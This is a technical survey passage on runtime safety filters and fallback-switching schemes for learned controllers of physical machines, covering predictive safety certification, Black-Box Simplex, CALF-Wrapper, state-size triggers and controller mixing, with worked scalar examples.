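Computing a safety value for every state becomes impractical beyond about four state variables, and a detailed model of an aircraft can have sixteen. A second family of methods avoids computing a large safe set in advance. The designer proves only that a simple controller keeps the machine safe once it is in a small terminal set, such as the states in which a pendulum hangs almost still. During operation, the monitor searches for a plan, which is a finite list of inputs that starts with the learned controller's command and brings the machine into the terminal set. If the monitor finds one, the machine carries out the command and the monitor stores the rest of the plan. Otherwise, the machine carries out the next input of the stored plan.

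### The induction, and four steps of a run

In the scalar example, where the next state is 1.2x + u, suppose the terminal set runs from −1 to 1 and the plan has four more inputs after the learned command. Full inward pushes bring the machine into the terminal set within n steps from any state within 5 − 4/1.2ⁿ of zero, which is 3.07 for n = 4. The monitor can therefore find a plan only when the learned command leads to a state within 3.07 of zero.

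| Step | State | Learned command | Where it would lead | Check | Input applied | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | +0.4 | 3.04 | succeeds | +0.4 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 3.04 | +0.5 | 4.15 | fails | −1, from the stored plan | 2.65 |
| 2 | 2.65 | +0.5 | 3.68 | fails | −1, from the stored plan | 2.18 |
| 3 | 2.18 | +0.3 | 2.91 | succeeds | +0.3 | 2.91 |

At step 0 the monitor stores four pushes of −1, which would take the machine from 3.04 through 2.65, 2.18 and 1.61 to 0.94. The two failed checks use up two of these pushes, and the successful check at step 3 replaces the remaining two with a new plan of four. If the checks had kept failing, the last two pushes would have brought the machine to 0.94, where the terminal set's controller would have taken over.

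The safety proof shows by induction that the monitor always has a plan that is safe from the current state. The designer supplies the first safe plan. Suppose the monitor has a safe plan at some later step. If a new plan passes the check, it replaces the old one. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the old plan. Either way, the machine carries out the first input of a safe plan, and the rest of that plan is safe from the state it reaches, so the monitor has a safe plan at the next step too. When a plan runs out, the machine is in the terminal set. As with Simplex, the proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works.

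This method can reject moves that the machine could recover from. At step 1, the monitor rejected a move to 4.15, although the fallback controller can recover the machine from anywhere up to 5. Ten-step plans would raise the monitor's limit to 4.35 and twenty-step plans to 4.90, but longer plans take more computation.

The terminal set can also grow during operation. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proves that every state at which a check has succeeded can be added to the terminal set, because the monitor has already found a way back from it. If the planning problem is convex, as it is for many linear machines, all the states between those points can be added too. In the example, the successful check at 2.20 extends the terminal set from 1 to 2.20 on that side, so four-step plans can then reach it from 3.65. In a simulation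 of a mass on a damped spring, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

### Plans that allow for model error

If the true growth factor is 1.25, the stored plan takes the machine from 3.04 to 1.66 instead of 0.94. The machine ends outside the terminal set, so the induction fails. The plan therefore has to work for every error within the disturbance bound.

For linear machines, Wabersich and Zeilinger plan an ideal path z with inputs v, as if there were no disturbance, and add a correction when the real state x strays from it:

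u = v + K(x − z)

Suppose an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 is added to the scalar machine's state at each step. Without correction, the deviation from the plan can reach 0.74 after five steps and 2.6 after ten, which is wider than the terminal set. With K = −0.7, the deviation halves before each new disturbance is added, so it never exceeds 0.2. The real path therefore stays inside a tube of that half-width around the ideal path. The monitor tightens every limit to make room for the tube. The ideal path must stay within 9.8 and end within 0.8 of zero, and its inputs must stay within 0.86 instead of 1, because the correction may need the other 0.14.

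Wabersich and Zeilinger's monitor is a filter, so it searches for the plan whose first input is closest to the learned command. If the ideal path can always remain in the terminal set, a plan always exists, because the old plan with one more step added is still a solution. But they also allow terminal sets that the machine may leave for a while without breaking a constraint. The search can then fail even though the machine is safe, and the filter uses the stored plan until the search succeeds again.

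In a test of the method on the simulated spring, the model's parameters were 20 per cent wrong. The learned signal alone broke a constraint within the first few steps, and the filtered signal broke none. The tube came from 600 measurements and was valid with a stated probability of 0.97, so the guarantee in that test was statistical.

A tube of fixed width needs one disturbance bound for all allowed states, which can make the recoverable region smaller than necessary. The scalar machine's model error of up to 0.05|x| reaches 0.5 at the edge of the allowed region. If the designer treats it as a disturbance of 0.5 everywhere, the machine is recoverable only up to 2.5, compared with 4 when the bound depends on the state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid this by limiting the search to plans that pass only through states and inputs where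 a statistical model's error is, with high confidence, below a set size. If every plan in the example must stay within 4, the disturbance is at most 0.2 and the machine is recoverable up to 4.

The constraint also accounts for uncertainty earlier than the monitors of Akametalu and Fisac and their colleagues, which react once a measurement has disagreed with the model. A plan through poorly known territory fails the check before the machine goes there.

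This predictive safety filter, as its designers call it, handles nonlinear machines by tightening the limits a little more at each step of the plan. At step i it removes a fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

of each limit, where ε is the margin for one step and ρ, a number below 1, describes how quickly a correcting controller could bring the machine back to its plan. Their simulated pendulum used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which removes 38 per cent of each limit by the twentieth and last step. A plan of 58 steps would have no room left at all.

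According to the main theorem, for every margin ε there is an error size small enough that a machine with a valid first plan stays within its limits for ever, with the probability the designer has chosen. The theorem doesn't give that error size, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it by simulation, reducing the permitted error until every sampled run respects the tightened limits. The error size an engineer would use therefore depends on how well the samples cover the machine's behaviour. In the test, the learned controller had to swing the pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, without breaking the limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved.

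Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, build the prediction from a Gaussian process and represent the possible states at each step by an ellipsoid. They compute the next ellipsoid by moving the current one through a linearised model, then enlarging it by the Gaussian process's interval and an upper limit on the linearisation error. Every ellipsoid must fit inside the allowed region, and the last must also fit inside the terminal set.

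The guarantee holds over the whole operating time with a probability of at least 1 − δ, which is much stronger than holding with that probability at each step. But it requires an upper limit on the norm of the unknown error, which users cannot verify here or in safe Bayesian optimisation. In their pendulum simulations, Koller and colleagues replaced the theoretical interval width with a fixed two standard deviations because the theoretical width can be too conservative. Those simulations show how the algorithm behaves but don't test the guarantee.

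In the same simulations, a longer plan wasn't always better. With one-step plans, the pendulum could explore only a thin strip around the terminal set. Four-step plans gathered the most information. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was so large at first that few plans fitted, and exploration was slow until the model improved.

### Parameter ranges that only shrink

*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) shows how the filter can improve its model during operation without invalidating the proof by induction. The proof assumes a linear system with a few unknown constants inside a known range. Each measurement rules out the values that are inconsistent with it.

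Suppose the scalar machine's growth factor lies between 1.15 and 1.25 and other disturbances are at most 0.01. With no input, the machine moves from 2 to 2.41, so the factor must be between 1.20 and 1.21. This narrower range moves the edge of the safe set from 3.96 to 4.71. Any plan that passed for every factor in the old range also passes for every factor in the new one, so the set of states with a valid plan never shrinks, a guarantee that a Gaussian process does not give.

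The method requires, though, that the range contain the true value and that this value stay constant. If damage later raises the factor to 1.25, the machine moves from 2 to about 2.50, which is inconsistent with every factor between 1.20 and 1.21. The range becomes empty, and the method has no step that widens it again. A designer who expects such changes needs a separate trigger, like the uncertainty monitor in *RSimplex*.

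In simulations of three masses joined by springs, the adaptive filter could initially find a plan from 62 per cent of the allowed region. This rose to 75 per cent after 30 seconds of learning the spring constants and to 79 per cent with an enlarged terminal set. The 2018 linear method, which has to treat the unknown constants as a disturbance, reached 38 per cent. With eight masses and sixteen state variables, the adaptive filter's corresponding figures were 24, 48 and 53 per cent, and the older method's tube was too complex to compute.

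### What engineers have to verify

The original Simplex design needs a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that this proof is often infeasible. For linear machines with linear constraints, a standard computation yields a fallback controller and its safe set, but they know of no direct equivalent for nonlinear machines. The requirement also excludes neural networks and other controllers that work well but are hard to verify.

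Black-Box Simplex verifies each plan instead of the controller that produced it. The learned controller proposes a command, and a fallback controller that hasn't been proven safe extends it into a plan. The monitor simulates the plan or, if the model includes uncertainty, computes all the states the machine could reach. It accepts the plan if every state is allowed and the machine could safely repeat the plan's last command forever. By the induction above, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers output.

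A monitor that rejected every plan would be just as safe, but it would never let the learned controller act. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the learned controller always keeps control. Its commands must always leave a way back to safety, the fallback controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must recognise every safe plan. In practice, a poor fallback controller reduces performance but not safety.

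Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance table designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. When three aircraft flew using the networks alone, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a simulation with twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all twelve still reached their targets without colliding.

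These results support the claim that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system, as long as the model is accurate. With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, six inches above the 1,500-foot minimum. A monitor that accepts plans that barely pass lets the machine use up nearly all of its safety margin. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet on straighter paths. Mehmood and colleagues correctly point out that a conventional proof also needs an accurate model, but a design that routinely operates at the limit depends on that accuracy far more often.

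Verifying the fallback controller beforehand also makes the check during operation quick and its duration predictable. A verified controller responds to the machine's actual state from anywhere in its safe set, whereas a stored list of commands fits one path. Mehmood and colleagues found that uncertainty in their robots' speeds made the range of possible positions grow over time, because the stored commands didn't compensate for it.

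Black-Box Simplex also doesn't entirely remove the need for advance proof. Repeating the last command for ever works for a robot that has stopped or for aircraft flying apart. It cannot work for the scalar machine, where a deviation from the balance point grows by 20 per cent a step under any constant input. For machines like this, Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending each plan near a stable point, in a region where engineers have proved that a simple controller works. An unstable machine still needs a proven fallback controller, but only for a small region, where the proof is much easier. The plans let the machine operate well outside that region. This makes the run-time approach the better choice for complicated machines with a good model and enough computing power. It offers less where engineers can already prove that a fallback controller works over a large set.

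Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, still prove safety in advance but look ahead for a different reason. Their learned controller picks actions from a table that estimates each action's long-term reward in each state. Dyna-Q trains this table partly on experience simulated with a model. An ordinary shield would intervene only when the next action is unsafe and then substitute any safe one, which can leave a robot oscillating at the boundary or stuck in front of an obstacle.

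Their shield instead checks whether the learned controller's actions would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, it copies the nearby part of the table, simulates how the learned controller and the shield would behave together, updates the copy with the results and picks an action from it. Before the robot moves, a one-step check still replaces any unsafe action with one from a proven safety controller, which the method assumes the designer already has. The safety theorem depends only on this last check, so an error in the simulation can produce a poor route but not an unsafe action. In gridworlds, where a simulated robot moves from square to square, short look-aheads could be enough to find the best path. The argument that the shield will find the best path requires a complete model, a static environment and a look-ahead that covers every reachable state.

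### When there is no plan, or no time to check one

The induction needs a first plan to start from. Mehmood and colleagues start their robots at rest, where zero acceleration is a safe plan, and give their aircraft an initial plan to circle forever. Koller and colleagues start inside the terminal set and use that set's controller for the whole first plan. If a machine starts elsewhere and the monitor finds no plan, none of the theorems applies. The theorems also don't apply if an obstacle appears across the stored path, because the plan passed its check using information that is now out of date.

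A computation that runs too long is easier to handle, because Black-Box Simplex abandons the check at the deadline and uses the stored plan, as if the check had failed. The same rule covers a controller stuck in an infinite loop. Separate hardware can keep a crash in either controller from stopping the monitor. The learned controller resumes control as soon as a check finishes in time and succeeds.

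Overruns can therefore reduce performance substantially. Checking a plan for seven robots with uncertain motion took Mehmood and colleagues about 2 milliseconds. Their aircraft simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. With fifteen aircraft on a single processor and a decision every two seconds, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight per decision, so longer plans would need parallel computation. Didier and colleagues report an average of 6 milliseconds per solution for three masses but 340 milliseconds for eight, which is longer than their simulated machine's 200-millisecond time step. A real machine with that solver would be safe, but the learned controller would hardly ever act, because the machine would follow its stored plan to the end and then stay under the terminal set's controller most of the time.

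The predictive safety filter is more vulnerable to overruns than the linear method. After a failed search, it searches again with a plan one step shorter instead of replaying the stored inputs, which lets it stay closer to the learned command. The proof shows that a shorter plan exists by relying on a correcting controller that the designer never has to construct. If the second search also runs out of time, the filter has no input ready that the proof covers. The linear method can compute its next command almost immediately from its stored inputs and the correction K.

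Returning control at the first successful check also has a drawback. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) warn in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of their work, that a learner separate from its filter may keep pushing towards the constraints, making the machine oscillate. Their algorithm plans a high-performance path and a path back to safety together and requires both to start with the same input, so the main controller takes the path back into account when it chooses a command.

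### Trying several fallback policies at once

A single fallback controller may be wrong for the situation. Braking may no longer prevent a collision on a road that has turned slippery, for example, while a lane change still would. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulate a whole library of fallback policies in parallel from the current state. For each policy π, the software records the smallest margin from any constraint over the next T seconds:

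H(x) = the minimum of h over the simulated path from x under π

where h is the margin at each state. A policy passes if H(x) is positive. Adding policies to the library can only increase the number of states from which at least one passes.

The software then treats each H as a control barrier function, a margin that the controller may not let fall faster than a set rate. This limit is stricter close to a constraint. Each passing policy then has a range of permitted inputs. The filter selects the policy with the largest range and applies the input in that range closest to the main controller's command. The largest range leaves the most freedom to follow the main controller, though another policy's smaller range may contain an input closer to that controller's command.

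Such a check is weaker than a plan that ends in a terminal set. Suppose the scalar machine is at 6 and the monitor simulates five steps of full inward pushes. The machine reaches 7.49, which leaves a margin of 2.51, so the policy passes even though the machine was already beyond recovery at 6. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and reserve the term "backup policy" for one that provably ends in an invariant set. Given a library of such policies and some further conditions, they prove that the filter always has a solution and that the machine stays safe.

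Other policies need only pass the weaker check because a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves often has no terminal set it can prove in time. Each sensor update can reveal free space or a new obstacle, so a policy that passed the check at one update may fail it at the next. If no policy in the library gives a usable range of inputs, the filter switches to a separate contingency control.

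## Proofs about falling back when a stability test fails

The plan-checking methods keep a machine within its constraints, but they don't ensure that it reaches its target. A drone that circles its landing pad forever would pass every check. Other proofs address whether the machine settles at its target. The methods they cover switch to the fallback controller when there is no evidence of progress.

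### Stability and safety

A machine can be safe without being stable, like the scalar machine that the fallback controller can only hold at 5.

The opposite case is easiest to see when the state has two numbers. Lu and Mo (2022), in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, use this machine as a small test case:

next x₁ = 0.8x₁ + x₂
next x₂ = 0.8x₂ + u

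With no input, both numbers eventually shrink to zero from any starting values, so the machine is stable on its own. But while x₂ shrinks, it feeds into x₁. Suppose x₁ is a position that must stay within 10 of the target, and the machine starts with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² + 10x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 360 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.8 | 266 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 3.84 | 240 |
| 3 | 11.52 | 3.07 | 227 |
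| 4 | 12.29 | 2.46 | 211 |
| 5 | 12.29 | 1.97 | 190 |
| 10 | 8.05 | 0.64 | 69 |

The position passes 10 at the third step, so the machine is unsafe from this start even though it is stable.

The last column gives a Lyapunov function, a function v that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The decrease test checks whether v is lower at the next state than at the current one. If v falls at every state where v is at most some number c, apart from the target itself, then a machine that starts in that set never leaves it and converges to the target. Checking one step from each state in the set is therefore enough to establish what happens over unlimited time. Engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

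Plain distance from the target doesn't work as v here, because it rises from 6 to about 7.7 in the first step. The function x₁² + 10x₂² works because it changes by −0.36x₁² + 1.6x₁x₂ − 2.6x₂² in one step, which is negative everywhere except at the target.

A designer who wants both properties must choose c so that the whole set fits inside the allowed region. Every state where v is at most 100 has x₁ between −10 and 10. Starting at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 gives v = 90, so the machine can't pass 10, and it peaks at about 6.1. Sha's ellipsoid in the original Simplex design combined the two properties this way. Many papers on learned controllers use "safe" for a stability guarantee alone, which makes their claims sound broader than they are.

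### Certifying a region of attraction despite model error

The decrease test needs the next state, and a model gives only a prediction. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, apply the test to the worst next state that the model considers plausible. Their statistical model predicts a next state μ with a standard deviation σ. They assume a multiplier β for which the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction, at all states and inputs together, with probability at least 1 − δ. If L_v limits how fast v can change from state to state, then

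worst next v = v(μ) + L_v βσ

A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid and requires v to fall by more than a margin that covers the gaps. If no state is further than τ from a grid point, the margin is

(L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v) × τ

where L_f and L_π limit how sharply the machine and the controller respond to changes in their inputs. A neural network with sharper responses therefore needs a finer grid. The algorithm then finds the largest c for which every grid point with v at most c passes.

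In the scalar example, let v be |x|, let the disturbance bound be 0.05|x|, and let the controller apply −0.5x up to its maximum push of 1. Beyond x = 2, the worst next state is 1.25x − 1, so v falls by at least 1 − 0.25x. On the finer grid, with τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.029 and the test succeeds up to x = 3.88, close to the true limit of 4. With τ = 0.1, it succeeds only up to 2.85. Even on the finer grid, the test fails within about 0.12 of the target, because v falls by less than the margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the designer already has a controller that works in a small set around the target.

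The learned controller may act only inside the certified region, where v provably falls. To gather data that might improve the controller, the machine may try other inputs there if the worst-case value of v at the next step is at most c. Otherwise, it falls back to the most recently certified controller. With c = 3.88, the machine may try an outward push of 0.5 anywhere up to x = 2.70. If an update shrinks the certified region, the algorithm can revert to the previous controller.

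The main theorem is that the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. Another theorem is that, after a finite number of measurements, the algorithm can safely explore at least as much as an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of v to within a small error. This theorem requires an upper bound on the norm of the model error, which users can't verify here or in safe Bayesian optimisation.

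Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, using a prior model with the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region of a small neural network had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region. But they fixed β at 2, which covers each state separately rather than all states at once, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to that run and the result is evidence only about one simulated pendulum. The grid grows with the number of state variables as fast as the grid for the safety value does, but the computing delay matters less here because a certified controller can keep running while the computer works on the next one.

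### Using a value estimate in place of a Lyapunov function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a controller network together with a critic network, which estimates the total future reward from each state. If the reward is highest at the target, the critic's estimate should rise as the machine approaches the target. The negative of the estimate then behaves somewhat like a Lyapunov function, and obtaining it requires no extra training.

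*A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that updates the critic during operation and uses a stabilizing controller whenever the update fails to keep this quantity decreasing. In *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a learning agent that stabilizes the machine in every training episode. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) removed the learning. Their CALF-Wrapper keeps a finished controller and its critic fixed, and needs no model of the machine.

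The wrapper stores a record, which starts as the critic's estimate at the initial state. At each step, if the current estimate exceeds the record by at least a chosen amount ν, the learned controller acts and the estimate becomes the new record. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, except that with a small probability ρ the learned controller acts instead. This exception keeps small errors in the critic from excluding the learned controller too early. The probability ρ must shrink over time so that the sum of its largest possible values is finite. By default, the fallback controller always acts inside the goal set, the region the machine should reach and stay in.

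Suppose the critic's estimate for the scalar machine is −|x|, ν is 0.5, and ρ is zero. The machine starts at 4, so the record is −4. The fallback controller moves it to 3.80, then 3.56, then 3.27. The estimate is now 0.73 above the record, which is more than ν, so the learned controller acts and the record becomes −3.27. If the learned controller pushes outward by 0.5, the machine moves to 4.43, and the fallback controller needs eight steps to bring it within 2.77 of zero, where the learned controller acts again.

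The critic's estimate can't exceed zero. The record starts at −4 and rises by at least 0.5 each time the estimate gives the learned controller a turn, so this can happen at most eight times. The number of random turns is also finite, with probability 1, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After the last turn of either kind, only the fallback controller acts. If it reaches the goal set from the state the machine is in at that point, so does the wrapped system.

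The main theorem states that if the fallback controller reaches the goal set in the limit with probability at least 1 − ε from every initial state, and the critic's estimate is bounded above, then the wrapped system also does so with probability at least 1 − ε. The designer can guarantee the bound by clipping the critic's output. Malaniya and colleagues clip it at 0 in tasks where no reward is positive.

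The stability comes entirely from the fallback controller, so the proof doesn't require the critic to be accurate or to be a Lyapunov function. The guarantee holds even with a useless critic, because the critic's value is bounded and can reach a new record only finitely many times. A good critic improves performance because the learned controller then acts at better moments. The comparison with Lyapunov functions explains the design.

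The proof therefore depends heavily on the condition "from every initial state". The scalar machine's fallback controller doesn't meet it, since it can't recover the machine from beyond 5. If the machine starts at 4.9, the fallback controller brings it to 4.38 in ten steps. The estimate has then improved by 0.52, so the learned controller acts and pushes the machine out to 5.76, from which it never returns. The wrapper doesn't test whether the fallback controller could still recover the machine after the learned controller acts. It suits machines whose fallback controller works everywhere but performs poorly, such as a robot arm with a provably stable controller that wastes energy.

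The theorem also gives no deadline for reaching the goal set. The default ρ at step t is p × λᵗ. With p = 1 and λ = 0.999, on average the learned controller acts in at least 91 per cent of the first 200 steps outside the goal set. The theorem still holds, but it gives almost no information about those 200 steps.

A second theorem gives probabilities for finite times under stronger conditions. The fallback controller must reduce the expected distance from the goal set at a known rate, and there must be no random turns in states where the critic's estimate is lower than at the starting state. The critic must also be continuous, and the states where its estimate is at least as high as at the worst state near the goal must form a bounded set. The expected distance then always stays below a constant Δ, and the probability that the machine goes further than R from the goal set at any point in n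 steps is at most nΔ/R. With Δ = 1 and 100 steps, this bound falls to 5 per cent only at R = 2,000, so it gives little assurance that the machine will stay near its target in the meantime.

Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations. With the wrapper, x₁ can swing past 10 on the way to the target as easily as it did when the two-number machine ran on its own. A machine with hard limits would also need a safety filter. That filter could override the fallback controller, so the goal-reaching theorem would no longer apply automatically.

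### A limit on the size of the state

The simplest trigger is a threshold on the size of the state, which requires no critic or certified region. Lu and Mo study this trigger for linear machines with random disturbances, where each controller multiplies the state x by a fixed gain K to get the input, u = Kx. The learned gain K₁ may be unstable, but the fallback gain K₀ is known to stabilize the machine. K₀ can be zero if the machine is stable without control, as many industrial processes are. When the size of the state reaches the threshold M, the fallback controller takes over for a dwell time of t steps.

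Their theorem states that the long-run average cost, a weighted sum of squared states and inputs, stays finite even if K₁ is unstable. Without the switch, an unstable gain would make that cost infinite. The argument is short for the scalar machine, if its input has no limit. Let K₀ be −0.7, so that the state halves at every step under the fallback controller and its square falls to a quarter. Let a be the larger of the two factors by which the controllers can multiply the state in one step, and W the variance of the disturbance. Below the threshold, the next squared state averages at most a²M² + W. Above it, the average is at most a quarter of the current square plus W. Whichever controller acts, the long-run average of x² is therefore at most

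(a²M² + W) / (1 − 0.25)

For M = 4 and W = 1, a mildly unstable learned gain of 0.1 gives a = 1.3 and a bound of about 37. A badly wrong gain of −3.2 gives a = 2 and a bound of about 87. The bound is finite for any learned gain, but the designer can't calculate it without knowing how bad that gain is.

Lu and Mo (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller*, removed this weakness by changing the trigger. The fallback controller now takes over when the two controllers' inputs differ by M or more. The applied input is then always the fallback controller's input plus a deviation smaller than M, so the learned controller can do no more harm than a disturbance of that size. Without noise, the scalar machine follows

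next state = 0.5x + (a deviation smaller than M)

and, starting from zero, stays within 2M of the target for any K₁. With M = 2, the limit is 4. The trigger adjusts itself to the learned gain, firing at 2.5 for the gain of 0.1 and already at 0.8 for the gain of −3.2. Lu and Mo prove the result for linear learned controllers, but this part of the argument uses only the limit on the deviation. It should therefore also cover a neural network that controls the same linear machine.

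A threshold can also interrupt a good learned controller when a large disturbance happens to push the state outward. Lu and Mo show that the extra cost of such false alarms is at most proportional to

t^(1/4) × exp(−cM²)

for Gaussian noise, where c depends on the machine and the controllers. If the exponential factor is 0.1 at some threshold, doubling the threshold reduces it to 0.0001. The same change roughly quadruples the cost bound for a bad controller, so a fairly high threshold is a good bargain. With heavier-tailed noise, where extreme disturbances are more common, the extra cost falls only in proportion to 1/M, and the bargain is much worse. The dwell time must be long enough for this result, though the cost is finite for any dwell time.

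These theorems, like CALF-Wrapper's, avoid computing a safe set by assuming that the fallback controller works from every starting state. A single gain can meet this assumption for a linear machine with unlimited input, but not for an unstable machine whose motors or valves have limits. A finite average cost also does not guarantee safety, since Gaussian noise will eventually push the state past any fixed limit. The size trigger is therefore most convincing for a machine that is stable when left alone, where the main danger is a learned controller that makes things worse.

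### Mixing the two controllers

A switch changes the input abruptly. A weighted average of the two controllers can avoid this, with a weight λ on the learned controller that reflects confidence in it and the remaining weight on the fallback controller. However, the average may be unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own.

*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a weighted average of two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller stabilizes it alone. The theorem covers linear machines with at least two state variables and an equal number of independent inputs. Take any weight strictly between 0 and 1, and any linear controller except one that brings every state to zero in one step. There is then another controller that stabilizes the machine on its own but makes it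 unstable when the two are mixed.

A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose that under controller A the machine moves by

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 4x₂
next x₂ = 0.5x₂

and under controller B by

next x₁ = 0.5x₁
next x₂ = 4x₁ + 0.5x₂

Under A, x₂ halves at every step, and once it has faded, x₁ fades too. B does the same with the roles reversed. An equal mixture gives

next x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂
next x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂

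From x₁ = x₂ = 1, both numbers become 2.5, then 6.25, and keep growing. Each controller alone lets one variable affect the other, which is harmless because the second doesn't affect the first. The mixture lets each variable affect the other, creating a feedback loop that neither controller has alone. Alternating between A and B at every step is also unstable. With a single state variable, the mixture can't become unstable this way, because the average of two factors between −1 and 1 is also between −1 and 1.

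Earlier work had ruled out such cases by assuming that the two controllers never differ by more than a fixed amount. Li and colleagues object that controllers often differ most when the state is large, and that there is little reason to combine two controllers that are already alike. Lu and Mo's later trigger resolves the first objection for linear machines because it enforces this limit on the difference instead of assuming it.

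As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a weight on the learned controller that can only decrease. It starts at 1 and falls at every step by at least a fixed amount α, or by more if recent measurements suggest that the learned controller's errors are large. It stops falling if the machine reaches its target exactly. Otherwise, with α = 0.05, the learned controller loses all influence within 20 steps.

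Their theorem covers a machine with a known linear part and an unknown remainder whose sensitivity to the state and input is at most C. The state shrinks exponentially in the long run if

C < (1 − r) / (C_F (1 + ‖K‖))

where K is the fallback gain and the constants r and C_F describe how quickly that gain makes the linear part settle. For the scalar machine with a fallback gain of −0.7, r is 0.5 and C_F is 1, so C must be below about 0.29. The bound also contains a factor that can grow with the number of steps before the weight reaches zero. A poor learned controller can therefore drive the state far out before the decay begins, and nothing in the theorem keeps it inside an allowed region.

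As with CALF-Wrapper, the machine is stable because the learned controller eventually stops acting. The learned controller's weight never rises, so the method can't restore it after a temporary problem. This keeps the proof simple but sacrifices later performance. A simulation of electric car charging, built from real charging records, gives some idea of the loss. Li and colleagues trained a controller on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. On other data from that period, the mixture earned about 7 per cent less reward than the learned controller alone. On data from 2021, when drivers' habits had changed, it earned about 27 per cent more. Li and colleagues note that the charging problem doesn't satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions, so these figures measure the method's usefulness but don't test its guarantee.

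### Building stability into the learned controller

All of these rules allow a learned controller that may be unstable and limit what it can do. The alternative is to train a controller that passes the decrease test on its own. The machine then doesn't need a fallback controller that works from any state, and it avoids the jolts of switching. The learned controller can also act all the time, whereas CALF-Wrapper and the decreasing weight eventually exclude it, however well it performs.

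Berkenkamp and colleagues certify a controller that is itself a neural network. In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning*, Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues (2019) also learn the Lyapunov function. This function is a neural network whose form makes it positive away from the target, so training only has to make it decrease over time. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the function to enlarge the region where it decreases and adjusting the controller to make it decrease faster, using the worst case among several predictions from an uncertain model.

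Training doesn't prove that the result is stable, so a separate check samples many states. The function's value must fall between an outer and an inner level. Inside the inner level it may rise, but never above the outer level. Meeting these conditions certifies that the machine settles near the target rather than exactly at it, which is more realistic when the model retains some error. However, sampling can miss states that fail. If 3,000 independent random states all pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of states fail, but the machine may visit those states often.

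If the check fails, Gallieri and colleagues continue collecting data with the previous safe controller, so the fallback happens between rounds of training and not in the middle of a manoeuvre. They tested the components separately on a simulated pendulum and left the complete learning loop for later work. They also concede that the method's basic assumption, that the model's range of predictions contains the true next state, is hard to meet for most neural networks.

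The case for built-in stability is strongest when one team controls the training, the machine has few state variables, and its behaviour changes little. It is weaker when engineers receive a finished controller they can't retrain, as Li and colleagues had in mind. Each new version of the controller also needs a new certificate, and avoiding that is the main attraction of Simplex. If damage makes the model error exceed what was assumed, a monitor like the one in *RSimplex* could detect the mismatch, but it would still need another controller to switch to.

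## Rules for giving control back to the learned controller

After the fallback controller has brought the machine back to safety, the problem that caused the fallback may still be there. The monitor therefore needs a test for giving control back to the learned controller, called the return condition, which can't simply be the opposite of the trigger condition. If the trigger condition stops holding after a few steps, that shows only that the machine has moved. The learned controller hasn't acted since the fallback, so there is no new evidence that it would do better.

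### Never, by hand, or after a worst-case check

The strictest rule is to never return control automatically. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early Simplex designs, a controller that had issued an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This simplifies the stability argument, because only the fallback controller acts after the switch. A person can also notice problems that the monitor can't measure, such as a damaged wheel. But a single gust of wind can end high-performance operation for the rest of the mission, and if the operator presses reset without finding the cause, the reset is no better justified than an automatic one after a fixed delay.

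*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, returns control to the learned controller automatically. It defines a "safer" set of states inside the safe set, from which the robot must stay in the safe set for two monitor periods whatever commands it receives. The monitor returns control when it finds the robot in the safer set, and takes control away again when two periods of arbitrary commands could lead the robot out of the safe set.

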